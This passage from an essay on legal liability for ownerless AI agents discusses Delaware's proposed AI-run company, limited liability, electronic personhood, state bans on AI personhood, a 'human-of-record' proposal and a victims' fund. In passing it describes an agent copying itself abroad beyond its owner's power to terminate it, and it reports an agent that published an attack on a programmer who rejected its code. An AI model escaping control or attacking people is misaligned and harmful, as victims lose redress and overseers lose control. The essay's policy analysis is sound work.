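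Delaware, where many American companies are registered, has a plan for companies run by AI agents (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Nay runs an AI company that is leading the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. An "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, while an agent managed its daily business. Its single owner, called its member, would have to keep enough money in it. The member would not have to pay the company's debts unless they failed to provide that money or used the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law.

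The plan is for a supervised 30-month trial. Each AIC would have to keep a log and tell its customers that it was an authorised test. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, requires the member to be an organisation rather than an individual, to accept the authority of Delaware's courts, and to swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent.

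The engineer would have had to set up an organisation to be the member, and the state would have had that organisation's name on file when he died. The plan therefore deals with ownerless systems mainly by preventing them, and offers less once a system has escaped. If an AIC's agent copied itself abroad, the member could no longer terminate it, regardless of what the member had sworn. A court could dissolve the company, but the copies would keep trading without one.

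Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that if no American state provides for businesses run only by machines, these businesses will move offshore, out of reach of any court. This is a fair argument about honest firms that want legal certainty, but a weaker one about anyone who wants to hide, since they could go offshore anyway. Hoel and Aguirre fear that allowing such companies would be a step towards giving AI systems rights, which would leave humans without power. They would require human control and registration, and they want AI decisions to be readable in court so that no one can use a machine to avoid liability.

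In October 2026 James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the state's plan to let AI agents run companies (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The plan was still only a proposal in mid-November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

### Why limited liability works badly for software

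A company's owners can normally lose only what they put into it. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this limit works tolerably for ordinary firms but would give the makers and owners of AI entities too little reason to be careful. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) gives three reasons.

AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a firm puts £1 million into a single company that runs a hundred agents, and one agent does £500,000 worth of damage. The company can pay the victim in full. If the firm instead gives each agent its own company with £10,000, the same victim gets only £10,000. Requiring each company to hold a minimum sum doesn't help much when the owner decides how many companies to create.

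Many entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail at once. Ordinary insurance works because losses, such as those from house fires, are usually spread out over time. The model's developer is best placed to prevent a shared defect, but Zucca finds that developers bear only a small fraction of the resulting losses under current law.

The last problem is that capital requirements may not reward developers for preventing rare shared failures. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. If a shared failure would happen only once in 300 years, the required amount may be the same whether or not the developer works to prevent it. Zucca recommends adding together the liabilities of all entities under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models, and requiring them to hold enough money to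 pay.

All this assumes that someone knows who controls the entities and who developed the model. In a third-degree escape, perhaps nobody knows who controls them. Engineers might still recognise the model. The grower would then have one solvent company to sue, the developer, if Zucca's rule were in force and the model was defective.

### Electronic persons

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a law. The resolution was only a request, although *Servers and Waiters* (Cofone, 2018) says the Parliament declared that robots are electronic persons.

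The Parliament's draft report had reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are simply tools of a maker, owner or user, so ordinary liability rules are no longer enough. This resembles the two-step argument about escape, which also moves from what a machine is like to who should answer for it. Cofone rejects the choice between tool and person. He would compare each system to the most similar thing the law already covers, such as an animal, a child or a company, depending largely on how unpredictable the system is and how far people treat it as human.

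More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. They thought it overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal personhood would suit robots. A robot with a human being's status would acquire human rights, and a company's status presupposes that there are people behind the company. In 2020 the Parliament itself said it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

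Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had already objected in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Like Leibo and colleagues, they treat legal personhood as a fiction that lawmakers can divide up as they like. But they think its purpose is to serve the people the law already protects, and they expect electronic persons to harm those people instead. Owners could use a robot to shield themselves from legal claims. And if a robot violated someone's rights, the victim might have no remedy if the robot had no money and could not be meaningfully punished.

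Something like this happened with the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing brokers and banks hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that the council was a separate legal person, so the states were not liable for its debts. The states later paid part of the money in a settlement, which creditors probably could not negotiate with a robot.

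The objection from Bryson and colleagues seems right when a system's owner is easy to find, because the victim would lose a defendant who has money and get one that has none. The objection is weaker for the greenhouse agent, because the grower has no one else to sue.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", so a river in Idaho presumably could not become a legal person as the Whanganui River did. North Dakota and Utah followed. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in its statutes, according to FastDemocracy.

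Other bills have not got as far. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action on it after 21 April. Ohio's bill would also declare that AI systems have no feelings, according to LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. A Kentucky legislator has proposed barring people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

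Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, criticises these laws in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). None of them expires, provides for a scientific review, or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. Rost suggests keeping the ban but letting it lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it. That would address their main worry, which the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill described as companies shifting "accidents onto the AI".

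Banning AI personhood is an indirect way to stop companies from blaming their AI systems. California directly bans blaming an AI system's autonomy and leaves the question of personhood open. A personhood ban may also be ineffective. Idaho's law preserves the legal status of companies, so a company run by an AI agent might still count as a person there even though the agent would not. A ban also changes nothing for the grower, because it confirms that the agent cannot be sued but doesn't provide anyone else to sue.

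If an AI system turned out to be a moral patient, a permanent ban would be much harder to defend. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that people could still switch off a system that had rights, which some worry would be impossible. On its reading of American law, they could suspend the system reversibly if they kept its weights and state, though permanent deletion might be harder to justify. The arrest of a ship is also a reversible suspension.

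### Responsibility laundering

Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, thinks that personhood for AI would encourage people to say "It wasn't me" and blame the agent. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, he calls this responsibility laundering. His example is an agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The person who ran the agent later contacted the programmer anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.

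The excuse would not reduce an owner's moral blame, since the owner would be just as much at fault even if the agent were guilty too. The legal danger is more serious, because limited liability does reduce what an owner has to pay.

Schiavi proposes that every agent work within written limits on what it may do, to whom and with what data. A publicly named human, the "human-of-record", would approve those limits, be able to stop the agent at any time, and remain answerable for it even if it went beyond them. This is stricter than Delaware's plan, which allows an organisation to be the owner, and it would cover an escape as long as the human-of-record was alive and within reach of a court. But the greenhouse agent's human-of-record would have been the engineer, so the scheme would need a rule for succession, perhaps one that switched an agent off if nobody took over within a month of its human-of-record's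 death.

A rule for ownerless systems could still help people escape responsibility, because it gives owners a reason to make their systems ownerless. An owner who expects large claims could route payments through an anonymous account and delete the records, so that victims could claim only against the agent and its £6,000. Leibo and colleagues could guard against this by treating the agent as a defendant of last resort and letting victims sue any owner who was identified later. Maritime law already works much like this, since a claimant who has arrested a ship can often sue the shipowner as well.

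### When there is nothing to seize

The table applies the proposals to the greenhouse agent. The entry for electronic persons assumes that the robot has only its own assets.

| Proposal | Who pays the grower | Whom a court can sanction | If the agent is hidden or has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action against the agent (Leibo and colleagues) | The agent, up to £6,000 and whatever a sale brings in | The agent, through suspension or loss of its registration | Nobody pays |
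| New owner (Fagan) | The creator's side, if traceable; a later owner pays for later harm | The owner | A bounty pays for the search, not for the tomatoes |
| AI company (Delaware) | The company, and its member in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or too little capital | The company, and sometimes the member | The member is known but may owe nothing more |
| Electronic person (European Parliament) | The agent | The agent | Nobody pays |
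| Human-of-record (Schiavi) | The named person | The named person | The named person still answers, if alive |
| Ban on personhood | Whoever is liable already | People and companies only | Nobody pays, unless someone else is liable |

Legal personhood would let a court rule against an AI agent, but it wouldn't give the agent any money to pay damages. The European Parliament recognized this in 2017, when its resolution mentioning electronic persons also suggested compulsory insurance and a fund to pay victims where there was no cover.

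If a hit-and-run driver injures someone in Britain and the police never find the car, the victim can claim from a body funded by motor insurers, who recover the cost through every driver's premiums. This scheme didn't require making cars legal persons or deciding what kind of thing a driverless car would be. A similar fund for AI could collect a levy from developers and pay the grower even if nobody knew who had built the greenhouse agent.

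A flat levy would have the fault that Zucca finds in limited liability, because a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. The fund could charge more for models that did badly in tests of whether they stay within their limits, as insurers charge more to drivers with convictions. The fund would also need someone to pursue the agent. The grower may have £90,000 by Christmas, but the other greenhouses the agent serves have the same thermometers and could suffer the same loss.
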